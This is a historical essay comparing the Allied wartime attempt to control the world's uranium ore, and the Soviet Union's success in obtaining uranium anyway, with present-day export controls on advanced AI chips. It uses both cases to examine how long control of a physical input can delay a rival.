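# The 1940s attempt to corner uranium and today's semiconductor export controls

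## Why uranium ore and advanced chips matter

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy or gain control of as much of the world's uranium ore as they could. One purpose was to keep the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union found uranium elsewhere and tested a bomb in August 1949. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried something similar with semiconductors. They use export controls, which are laws that forbid selling listed goods or knowledge abroad without a government licence, to try to keep China from getting the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them.

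In both cases, countries that led in a technology they thought decisive tried to hold back a rival by controlling a physical good it needed. What determines how long such control lasts?

Governments try to control physical inputs because ideas spread and are hard to take back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing the rivalry between states over AI, argues that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that a government can track and stop people from smuggling. It recommends treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium.

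Five weeks before the first atomic test, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the US government that it could not avoid an arms race by "cornering the raw materials". The seven scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and their reasons were mostly geographical. The old Czechoslovak uranium deposits lay outside Western control. The Soviet Union was already mining radium, which comes from uranium ore, and it covered a fifth of the world's land, so they thought US policy could not safely assume that it lacked large reserves. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, but they did not estimate how much time cornering the ore could add.

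### From ore to bomb

Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going, in which each splitting atom throws out neutrons that split more atoms. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American study of 1946 on the international control of atomic energy, treated this as the fact that made control thinkable at all: if bombs could come from clay or iron, the problem would be vastly harder. (Thorium, a more common metal, can also yield an explosive, but only with uranium to start the process.)

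About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself but turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. Either uranium-235 or plutonium can be used to make a bomb, and both can be produced from uranium ore.

The plutonium route starts with crushing the ore and treating it with chemicals to produce uranium oxide (U3O8), a black powder that is about 85% uranium by weight and the usual form for trading and counting uranium. Chemists then purify it further, because traces of elements such as gadolinium absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor from working. Next they turn it into metal, a process American chemists learned to carry out in quantity only in 1943. Workers load slugs of the metal into a reactor, where uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons that convert some of the uranium-238 into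 plutonium. At the first big American production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, this took about six weeks, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). Operators then dropped the slugs into tanks of water to cool and sent them to a chemical plant, which separated out the plutonium.

Enrichment, the other route, needs no reactor. It raises the share of uranium-235 until the uranium itself can be used in a bomb. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the more common uranium-238, so enrichment plants have to separate them by a tiny difference in weight. During the war, this required enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

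Capacity for some of the middle steps was scarce too. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), the Canadian refinery at Port Hope was one of the few plants in the world in the late 1930s that could turn pitchblende, a rich uranium ore, into oxide. This scarcity was temporary because a country with a chemical industry could build a refinery, even though it could not create a uranium deposit. An American company finished another plant at Tonawanda, New York, in July 1943, and by December it was running at 110% of its designed output of 47 tonnes of oxide a month.

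### A fixed quantity of uranium, from rich rock or poor

A small lump of plutonium or uranium-235 will not explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit another atom. Engineering can reduce the minimum amount a bomb needs but not eliminate it. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, held about 6 kg of plutonium. Making it took about 24 tonnes of uranium in the Hanford reactors, or one tonne for every 250 grams of plutonium. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, held about 60 kg of highly enriched uranium. The usual figure for the natural uranium used to make it is 8.3 tonnes, which seems to be a minimum because that much contains only about 59 kg of uranium-235, leaving little room for waste.

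Inspectors still use quantities of this size. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

The first plutonium bomb takes more uranium than the second, because a reactor below a minimum size can't sustain a chain reaction, and a country must fill the whole reactor before it gets any plutonium. In 1942 American officials estimated that the experimental reactors at Chicago alone would need 41 tonnes of oxide, and a production reactor needs far more. Once running, the reactor produces plutonium steadily. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, gives 500,000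 to 1,500,000 kilowatts as the reactor power needed to make a kilogram of plutonium a day. At that rate, the first Hanford reactor, designed for 250,000 kilowatts, would make enough plutonium for a Fat Man bomb in 12 to 36 days.

A rival needs a large but limited amount of uranium, which is small compared with the world's supply. By the end of 1946, the Manhattan Project had gathered about 9,100 tonnes of oxide, more than 300 times what went through the reactors for one Fat Man bomb. Anyone trying to corner the ore therefore has to control nearly all of it, because a rival needs to find only a small fraction.

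The cost of that sliver depends on ore grade, the share of an ore's weight that is uranium. The lower the grade, the more rock a country must mine and treat for each tonne of metal. The table shows how much ore is needed to produce the 24 tonnes of uranium for one Fat Man bomb, generously assuming that the mill loses none.

| Ore | Oxide content | Ore grade (uranium) | Ore needed for 24 tonnes of uranium |
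|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe, Belgian Congo | 65% | 55% | 43 tonnes |
| Great Bear Lake, Canada | 1% | 0.85% | 2,800 tonnes |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 0.25% | 0.21% | 11,300 tonnes |
| Ore that most mines of the time thought good | 0.03% | 0.026% | 94,000 tonnes |

The ore in the bottom row requires more than 2,000 times as much digging as the ore in the top row, but it yields the same metal. A state with enough miners and machinery to work poor ore gets the same plutonium as one with an exceptionally rich deposit in the Congo, only later or at greater expense. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* similarly noted that uranium is fairly abundant around the world, but that high concentrations occur only under very special geological conditions.

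Even the link between grade and cost is weaker than the table suggests. The Manhattan Project paid $3.27 per kilogram of uranium in Congolese ore, but $1.81 per kilogram in the much poorer Colorado sands. Much of the Colorado material was waste from mining vanadium, a metal used to harden steel, so the vanadium producers had already paid to dig it up. The project also spent less on raw materials ($27.6 million) than on refining and processing them ($58.6 million).

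### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory reproduces on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, and the process repeats dozens of times to build up layers. The factory cuts the finished wafer into chips, and packaging plants join them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds them data quickly. Server makers mount the chips on boards. A data centre links thousands of these chips and supplies the electricity and cooling.

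Few firms can do these things. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that some other steps also depend on a single company. The paper compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, but notes that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, because the chip is where the processing happens. This difference matters for embargoes because a bomb uses up its plutonium, while a chip that evades the controls keeps computing for years and a lithography machine that evades them keeps producing chips.

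AI developers need large numbers of chips both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model as huge amounts of data pass through it, and developers spread that work over thousands of chips because a few would take far too long. Running the finished model (inference) takes computing power for every request, so demand grows with the number of users and the amount of work each one requests.

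The research group Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A million Google chips that each do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, when Epoch AI announced the database in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put their power needs at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. These estimates draw on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and the uncertainty intervals around most of them span a factor of two.

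Experts disagree about how long a chip stays useful. Those who spoke to CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) said a chip can train large models for 18 months to three years, and do lighter work for several more. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. A lot of money depends on the answer. Fortune (2025) reported the investor Michael Burry's estimate that big technology firms would understate the falling value of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. It also reported a rebuttal from the research firm Alpine Macro, which thought such fears were overstated.

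Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, is pessimistic about how long chips stay competitive. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, he argues that firms write off chips over five or six years, but the chips may be competitive at the frontier for only one or two. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, and each does more computing per watt, so a data centre short of electricity may benefit from replacing chips that still work. The rent for an Nvidia H100 fell from over $8 an hour to around $2.50.

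His argument assumes that the owner can buy the newer chip. A country under an embargo may not be able to, and without a replacement it has good reason to keep the old chip running. Its stockpile loses importance mostly because stockpiles elsewhere grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If that pace continued, a country that bought nothing would see its share of the total fall to a ninth of its starting level in two years, even if none of its chips failed.

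### Chokepoint, denial and delay

A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few producers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the chokepoints in chipmaking as highly concentrated, difficult to replicate and necessary, and a chokepoint must be all three. In 1944, the supply of rich uranium ore was concentrated, and uranium was necessary. The weak point was that a rival might have been able to use poorer ore instead.

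The number of producers shows how concentrated supply is, but not how long a determined state would need to become a producer itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts chip supply, where some steps depend on a single company, with the dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The group is a set of states that coordinate their nuclear exports. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the narrow chip supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, partly by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment, which implies that policy is needed to maintain the concentration.

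Denial means that the rival never gets the good. Delay means that the rival gets it later or at a higher cost. A simple relation connects them:

time to reach a requirement = (quantity needed − stock in hand) / yearly supply

A hypothetical country that needs 100 tonnes of uranium, has 20 and can get 20 a year will have enough in four years. If an embargo halves its yearly supply, the wait grows to eight years. If its army then captures another 40 tonnes, the wait drops back to four years, so the embargo has caused no net delay. An embargo amounts to denial only if the country's stock is too small and it can get no more uranium. If it can get any, even from poor ore, the embargo only delays it.

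The relation covers only the uranium. Suppose the same country also needs five years to build its reactor, which it does while it collects the ore. At 20 tonnes a year, it has enough ore after four years and must still wait a year for the reactor. An embargo that stretches the wait for ore to eight years therefore delays the bomb by three years.

For chips, the quantity needed may change over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs the equivalent of 100,000 chips, has 20,000 and can get 40,000 a year. If the requirement stays fixed, the country meets it in two years. If the requirement rises by 20,000 a year, because the country wants to match a leader who keeps buying, it takes four. If it rises by 40,000 or more a year, the country never catches up, so even a leaky embargo comes close to denying it the chips it needs.

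But the requirement can also fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that controls give a rival more reason to look for such methods. If the country only wants to reach a set level of capability, and better methods cut the requirement by 40,000 chips a year, it waits one year.

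## Buying up the world's uranium ore, 1940 to 1945

The United States first bought uranium to build a bomb, and only later to keep the ore from others. Most of it came from one mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. A Belgian businessman had shipped the first thousand tonnes to New York two years before the US Army went looking for uranium.

### Sengier's drums on Staten Island

Edgar Sengier directed Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe mine. The company dug the ore for its valuable radium and sold some of the leftover uranium for colouring glass and ceramics. This market was so small that by 1937 Union Minière had thirty years' supply on hand and closed the mine.

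In May 1939, a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission, the British government scientist Sir Henry Tizard warned Sengier that his uranium could mean catastrophe for both their countries if an enemy got hold of it. Union Minière then had 59 tonnes of ore concentrate in Britain, worth about £19,000, and the British government bought one ton.

Sengier left for New York that September, after arranging to send the company's radium and uranium out of Belgium. The radium left, but about 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds were still there when the Germans overran the country in May 1940. Sengier feared that they would take the Congo next, so in August he ordered his staff there to ship part of the stockpile to the United States. By December, 1,139 tonnes of ore had reached New York, where it was stored in a Staten Island warehouse in 2,006 steel drums marked "uranium ore". Kenneth Nichols,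 the army officer who later bought it, thought Sengier's motives were "partly patriotic, partly commercial", since the company also wanted a supply of radium in America in case it lost Europe.

For almost two years American officials showed no interest in the ore. Sengier met State Department officials in March 1942, but they asked only about cobalt, because nobody had told them about the atomic project. In July the committee of scientists running the project thought it needed no more than the 54 tonnes of oxide it had ordered from Eldorado, a Canadian mine near the Arctic Circle.

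The committee changed its mind in August because of Boris Pregel, a dealer who represented both Eldorado and Union Minière. Pregel wanted to buy about 450 tonnes of Sengier's ore and had applied for a licence to export it to Eldorado's refinery. The committee realised that it might be paying the price of ore mined in the Arctic for ore that came from Staten Island. On 11 September its superior, Vannevar Bush, asked the army to impose export controls on uranium.

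A week later Nichols went to Sengier's office, where Sengier told him, "You can have the ore now." They wrote an eight-sentence agreement on a yellow legal pad. The United States would buy the ore on Staten Island and have first claim on another 2,700 tonnes above ground in the Congo. They settled on $1.60 a pound, with $1 going to Union Minière's American subsidiary, African Metals, and 60 cents to Eldorado for refining. African Metals also kept the radium in the ore.

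The ore on Staten Island was about 65% oxide, so the drums held roughly 740 tonnes of oxide, enough for about 26 Fat Man bombs at 24 tonnes of uranium each. Above ground at the mine were about 900 tonnes of ore of the same quality and 1,800 tonnes of waste containing up to 20% oxide, which together held as much as 950 tonnes of oxide. The Manhattan Project's original target was 1,500 tonnes of oxide by the middle of 1944, which it could have met entirely with rock mined before the war.

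To get the ore out of the Congo, American army engineers improved the railways and built a port at Matadi, because they considered the port of Lobito, in neutral Angola, a security risk. From January 1943 the ore travelled through Matadi in sealed barrels marked "Special Cobalt". Shipments averaged about 410 tonnes a month between December 1942 and May 1943, more than the refineries could process. About 180 tonnes were lost at sea when a German submarine sank one shipment and an accident destroyed another.

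### Reopening the mines

Eldorado had also closed, in June 1940, with five years' stock in hand. A party of 25 flew in to reopen it in April 1942. Water had filled the mine and rotted its timbers, and the miners had to thaw the rock with electric heaters. Boats could reach the site only from early July to early October, so American and Canadian military aircraft carried some of the ore out.

In June 1942 British officials asked Canada to bring Eldorado under government control. Uranium prices were rising, and they suspected that Pregel was trying to corner the market. The Canadian government began to buy the company's shares in secret. It first bought a quarter of them from Eldorado's co-founder, Gilbert LaBine, paying C$1.25 each when the market price was 40 cents. It took over the rest in January 1944.

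Government ownership of the mine did not guarantee Britain any uranium. American orders placed in 1942 were enough to occupy the mine until the end of 1944. Britain had already let the Americans take 18 tonnes of oxide meant for itself, and it now had none for the reactor its scientists were planning in Montreal. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement*, which set up a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members. One of its jobs was to allocate materials in short supply.

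Reopening Shinkolobwe took longer. General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, tried to arrange it in the autumn of 1943. Sengier reported that the mine could produce another 9,100 tonnes of ore containing 50 to 60% oxide, but would need 18 to 20 months to restart. The company had to pump out the water, find workers and divert electricity from its copper mines. The repairs and electricity cost about $550,000, which was little for such a rich deposit. The delay came from restarting the mine and negotiating with the Belgian government in exile. Open-cut mining resumed in 1944 and underground mining in 1945.

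By January 1947, the Manhattan Project had gathered roughly 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide from five sources. The amounts below add up to slightly more because that total is rounded.

| Source | Oxide (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 68.3% |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 1,224 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 1,031 | 11.1% |
| Captured in Europe | 436 | 4.7% |
| Stocks bought on the American market | 245 | 2.6% |

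Some of the Congolese ore was poorer than Sengier's best. The project had extracted 3,501 tonnes of oxide from about 27,000 tonnes of African ore, an average of 13%. At that grade, a Fat Man bomb takes about 220 tonnes of ore, compared with 43 tonnes at 65%. The African ore was still, on average, more than ten times as rich as the Canadian deposit.

The stocks bought on the American market came from industries that used uranium as a colouring or a chemical. In January 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, banned the sale of uranium for ceramics, and in August it restricted its use in photography. The Manhattan Project then bought whatever dealers and manufacturers still held.

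### The Murray Hill survey

Before Groves could try to control the world's uranium, he had to find out where it was. His secret survey was code-named Murray Hill, after an area of New York. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the survey's staff read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. Groves also sent geologists abroad.

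A survey like this can find only deposits that somebody has described or that a geologist can visit. There had been little reason to look for uranium before the war, and Groves's geologists could not visit the Soviet Union, so the survey's conclusions were weakest for the country that worried Groves most.

Keeping the programme secret sometimes conflicted with keeping uranium from the Soviet Union. In March 1943 the United States supplied the Soviet Union with 680 kilograms of uranium under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid to allies. Groves believed that refusing would reveal that the Americans were working on a bomb. The shipment was small, under 3% of the uranium needed for one Fat Man bomb.

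### The Combined Development Trust

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement that created the Trust on 13 June 1944. According to an editors' note to a memorandum by David Lilienthal, who led the American study of atomic control in 1946, the Trust's main function was to control and develop uranium and thorium supplies outside the United States, the United Kingdom, the Dominions, India and Burma. The Dominions were self-governing members of the British Empire, such as Canada, Australia and South Africa. Governments were supposed to manage the ore in the excluded territories themselves.

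Groves chaired the Trust, which answered to the Combined Policy Committee. The British trustees were Sir Charles Hambro, who headed the British raw materials mission in Washington, and Frank Lee of the Treasury. George Bateman represented Canada.

The Trust could buy ore, sign long contracts and pay for mines without explaining itself to a legislature. Between 1944 and the end of 1947, Groves deposited $37.5 million for it in a special account that was exempt from the usual audit. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes this as Groves's personal bank account and says its purpose was to avoid oversight by Congress. Secrecy was also useful commercially, because a mine owner who knew that two governments wanted all the uranium in the world could have asked for much more money.

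Britain made its own approach to Australia. In September 1944, Stanley Bruce, the Australian high commissioner in London, relayed the terms to his prime minister, John Curtin (Bruce, 1944, *Bruce to Curtin*). The British government wanted an option to buy Australia's uranium for a minimum period, however long the war lasted, because it expected the "defence project" to continue indefinitely after the war. In return, it would pay up to £A45,000 towards developing the deposits.

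### The agreement with Belgium

The Trust's most important deal was for uranium ore from the Congo. Britain led the negotiations because British shareholders owned 30% of Union Minière and the Belgian government was in exile in London. The parties agreed on the outline in May 1944 and completed the deal in late September, a few weeks after the Allies liberated Brussels.

The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the terms to the American ambassador in London on 26 September (Spaak, 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). Under these terms, African Metals would sell the Trust ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds of oxide, or 1,560 tonnes. Belgium guaranteed the delivery, and the two Allied governments guaranteed that the Trust would take it. They also promised to help the company get the equipment it needed to reopen the mine.

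The memorandum left the price to a separate contract between the Trust and African Metals. If that contract kept the 1942 rate of $1 a pound before refining, the whole quantity would have cost about $3.4 million.

Britain and the United States had the right of first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo until ten years after the contract was completed. Belgium had to offer them the ore before selling it to anyone else. This right gave them less control than owning the mine would have, because they had to keep buying the ore to keep it out of other hands, and the right would expire.

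Belgium reserved reasonable quantities of Congolese ore for its own research and industry, but it could not use the ore for energy without British and American consent. It sold the rest partly in exchange for the right to participate on "equitable terms" if Britain and the United States used the ore for commercial nuclear energy, an industry that did not yet exist.

The governments agreed to secrecy as part of the deal, which they made through an exchange of letters. According to a later record published by the State Department, Belgium's foreign minister and ambassador were convinced that this form made it an "agreement" but not a "treaty".

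Union Minière bargained harder once the war was over. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, record two further contracts with African Metals, which insisted on a gold clause, tying the price to gold so that the seller would lose nothing if the currency fell in value. American law did not allow such a clause, so Britain accepted it for its share of the cost and the United States paid a 15% premium on its share instead.

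### Brazil, Travancore, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden

Much of the Trust's work outside the Congo concerned thorium, which a reactor can turn into uranium-233, a material that can sustain a chain reaction. The main source of thorium was monazite, a mineral found in beach sands in Brazil and in Travancore, a princely state in south-west India.

Brazil signed an agreement on its monazite sand with the United States in July 1945. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed that year to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. By December, Groves thought it was time to buy some of the sand.

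Britain was still negotiating with Travancore at the end of 1945, but it already had most of what it wanted. Groves told the committee that mining had stopped and that the export of monazite and its products was under full control. This kept the material from other countries as effectively as buying it would have, and cost less, but it depended on the local government's continued cooperation.

Portugal's uranium deposits were small, but Groves thought they were large enough for a country that controlled them to do extensive experimental work. The Trust was trying to secure all of them. It had not won control of Sweden's ore by December 1945, when Groves named Sweden as a possible challenger because it had both large deposits and the industry to use them.

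The approaches worked best where a government depended on Britain or the United States, or at least wanted their goodwill. Belgium needed equipment and help with its recovery, and Travancore was under British supremacy. Sweden had come through the war neutral and undamaged, and had less reason to give up control of its ore.

### Removing uranium from Germany

The uranium that Union Minière had failed to ship in 1940 was still in Europe, and contracts could not keep it from the Soviet Union. The Alsos Mission, a Manhattan Project intelligence unit, was assigned to find it. The unit followed the Allied armies and sometimes moved ahead of them.

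In September 1944 the Alsos mission seized Union Minière's records in Antwerp, which showed that more than 1,000 tonnes of refined uranium had gone to Germany. The team found 62 tonnes at the company's refinery in Olen, but another 73 tonnes had gone to France before the German invasion. Using a Geiger counter, they found 28 tonnes of this in barrels at an arsenal in Toulouse, but nobody ever found the rest.

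The largest stock was at Stassfurt, in central Germany. American troops captured the town on 15 April 1945, but the Allies had assigned the area to the Soviet Union. An Alsos team arrived two days later with Hambro, one of the Trust's British members. In ten days the team removed 260 truckloads of ore and other uranium compounds, weighing about 910 tonnes. The Royal Air Force flew most of it to Britain, and the rest went by train and ship.

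The Auer company processed uranium for the German atomic project at a factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The town was also in the future Soviet zone, but the Western armies had no prospect of reaching it before the Soviets. Groves asked for an air raid, and American bombers attacked the factory on 15 March 1945.

Alsos also recovered about 7 tonnes of oxide at Stadtilm and 1.4 tonnes of uranium metal that German scientists had buried in a field at Haigerloch. In all, the material it captured in Europe contained 436 tonnes of oxide. This was a small part of the American supply, but it would have been enough for about 15 Fat Man bombs. Alsos missed some German stocks, which Soviet search teams soon found.

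### Groves's letter of December 1945

By the end of 1945 the Trust had enough information to estimate its share of the world's uranium. *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), a report to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, dated 3 December, gave the shares held by what Groves called the "Trust group of nations".

| What Groves measured | Trust group's share | Who had the rest |
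|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries then producing | 97% | Not named |
| Large lower-grade deposits suited to early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be usable in ten years or more, if cost is ignored | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
| World supply of thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not named |

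Later accounts usually quote the 97% figure. It measures current production, so it leaves out deposits not being mined at the time, however large, and uranium already above ground. It also lumps together different kinds of control. The United States had sovereignty over Colorado, but in the Congo the Trust had only a purchase contract and a right of first refusal.

The 3% of world uranium output that the United States and Britain did not obtain could still have supplied enough uranium for one Fat Man bomb a year. Between Japan's surrender and the end of March 1946, the two countries received ore containing 770 tonnes of oxide, a rate of perhaps 1,200 tonnes a year. If that was 97% of world output, the other 3% was about 37 tonnes of oxide a year, which contains 31 tonnes of uranium. The estimate is rough, and no single rival necessarily had access to all of this ore, but a country that did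 could have collected 100 tons of uranium in about three years.

Groves used 100 tons as the threshold, assuming that this was the smallest practicable working stock of uranium and thorium for an atomic energy project. The assumption was reasonable for a country that had to fill its first reactor, but it understated the importance of small deposits, which a country could combine or use to top up a captured stock.

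The 60% figure covers only large deposits that a company could develop soon and at a commercial price, but a state that wants a bomb may not care about the price. The 60% also relies on South Africa, a Dominion with its own government, and the other 40% was all in Sweden.

Groves's estimate of the Trust group's share fell to 35% when he dropped the cost limit and looked ten years or more ahead. He placed the other 65% in the Soviet Union and Argentina but did not say how much each had. India's part of the 35% depended on British rule, which ended in August 1947.

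He also gave no tonnages, which matter more than shares to a country that needs only a limited amount. In a hypothetical case where these low-grade deposits held 50,000 tons of uranium and the Soviet Union had a tenth of it, the Soviet share would look small, but its 5,000 tons would be fifty times Groves's minimum working stock.

Groves knew that cost was the weak point in the plan. He wrote that Russian resources were far inferior and in all probability unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". According to the State Department minutes, when the Combined Policy Committee discussed the letter, members heard that developing the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique. Groves added that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, but this reflected the findings of the Murray Hill survey, whose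 geologists could not inspect the country.

He thought Argentina and Brazil might eventually become challengers, but only with a scale of industrial development that seemed improbable. Brazil's inclusion is odd because he also counted its thorium as under the Trust group's control, although its agreement to sell sand did not make it a permanent member of the group.

Geologists also thought new discoveries were "not improbable" in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa (now Angola). Groves dismissed the danger because these places lacked the industry to use the uranium. But the ore could be shipped elsewhere, as Sengier's had been, and a stronger country might mine it. Soviet troops were occupying Manchuria when Groves wrote the letter.

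Groves did not mention Czechoslovakia or the Soviet zone of Germany, though the Franck Report had pointed to the old Czechoslovak deposits six months earlier. He treated Soviet resources as if they would stop at the Soviet border. A forecast based on who owned which deposits in 1945 could easily miss a country that was about to fall under Soviet control.

In the letter, Groves called all the figures "rough approximations" and said they were constantly changing. He also said there was "no possibility" of acquiring complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium. He wanted the information kept secret even from Americans, some of whom might try to profit from it.

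At the same meeting, Groves asked the committee to restate the Trust's policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits and supplies. Patterson saw no alternative, at least until the powers could agree on a wider arrangement with adequate assurances, and the committee approved. Its members had just heard that the policy could not fully succeed, but partial control could still make uranium slower and more expensive for a rival to get.

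Groves planned to bring high-grade ore under the Trust's control by digging it up as early as possible. He hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, about when the right of first refusal would expire. He expected that Belgium would by then have little rich ore left to sell to anyone else.

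## How the Soviet Union got its uranium, 1945 to 1949

The uranium for the first Soviet reactors and bomb came from captured German stocks, from mines in Czechoslovakia and Saxony, and from poor deposits in Central Asia and Ukraine. The captured stocks arrived before any of the new mines had produced much. The best-known source is Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, whose ore Marie and Pierre Curie had used in their experiments. But Saxony, which hardly anyone thought important in 1945, soon produced far more.

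### A laboratory with 7 tonnes of oxide

Igor Kurchatov was the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project and ran its only atomic laboratory, Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) puts the laboratory's stock in May 1945 at 7 tonnes of uranium oxide, which contains about 6 tonnes of uranium. Kurchatov needed 46 tonnes for his first research reactor, F-1, and another 150 tonnes for the first plutonium production reactor, A, so he had about 3% of what the two required.

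The 1943 Lend-Lease shipment of uranium made little difference. Oleynikov counts only 10 kg of metal and 300 kg of oxide and nitrate, less than half the 680 kg given in some other accounts. Groves had hoped to track the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

The Soviet Union had its own uranium deposits, but they were poor and there had been little reason to mine them. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the industry to Tiuia-Muiun in present-day Kyrgyzstan, where a Russian company began mining in 1908 for the radium in the ore. The mine closed in 1936 after miners hit groundwater. Geologists found the other main deposit, Taboshar in what is now northern Tajikistan, after they noticed a highly radioactive sample in a museum's rock collection and traced it to its source. Soviet scientists needed more uranium to look for a use for it, but without a use they could not justify the cost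 of extracting it from such poor ore. By the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tonnes of uranium.

The German invasion stopped the search in June 1941. In late 1942 the State Defence Committee, the wartime body that Stalin headed, ordered uranium mining to resume and reopened the mine at Taboshar. Two years of prospecting found no new deposits. In December 1944 the committee handed the mines to the NKVD, the secret police, which sent prisoners from its labour camps to work in them. In spring 1945 the NKVD counted only 430 tonnes of available ore. If the ore was as poor as most Central Asian ore, it held about 0.3 tonnes of uranium.

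### Uranium captured in Germany

In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, proposed sending teams to Germany to look for atomic technology and the people who had created it. His deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin, who was already responsible for the uranium mines, took charge of the search. Almost 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany, at a time when Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff. Oleynikov thinks their absence must have stopped nearly all work in Moscow for about two months.

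A smaller group started in Vienna, where it collected about 340 kg of uranium metal and learned which German companies might have made more. One was Auer. American bombers had damaged its Oranienburg factory in March, in a raid Groves requested, but Soviet searchers still found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide there, along with technical specifications and descriptions of how Auer had processed it. They dismantled the equipment and took Auer's chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, to the Soviet Union, where he helped look for a site for a uranium factory.

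The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin began their own search before they heard about Oranienburg. At a former paint factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper directed Kikoin to a small building where people had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of it, but the physicists could not work out where. They had one of the company's managers arrested. He refused to tell them, so they handed him to Soviet military counterintelligence, and by the next morning he had said the uranium went to a town called Neustadt.

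Germany had about twenty towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without finding the uranium. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they searched a tannery's warehouse and saw only barrels of lead, which the tannery used to treat hides. Then the chief engineer mentioned that the barrels next to the lead held another company's goods, which turned out to be more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide.

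According to Ichikawa's *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (2021), about 100 tonnes of the captured oxide that Kikoin and his colleagues found came from Belgian Congo ore that had reached Germany after it occupied Belgium. So uranium from the Congo, which the United States and Britain had tried hardest to control, helped start the Soviet programme.

In 1946 Kurchatov reported that the searchers had brought back 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov says this agrees with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe, but the reported amounts, "nearly 100" and "more than 100" tonnes, add up to 300 only if the second find was about twice as large as the phrase suggests.

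The difference affects whether the German uranium could have filled both reactors. If all 300 tonnes were oxide, they contained about 254 tonnes of uranium, or 30% more than F-1 and A needed together. This would have left room for losses during refining, and it supports Oleynikov's conclusion that the German uranium was enough to start both. If there were only 200 tonnes, they contained about 170 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill F-1 and at most five-sixths of A. Kurchatov's 300 tonnes is probably the better figure, since he was reporting on material his own project was using.

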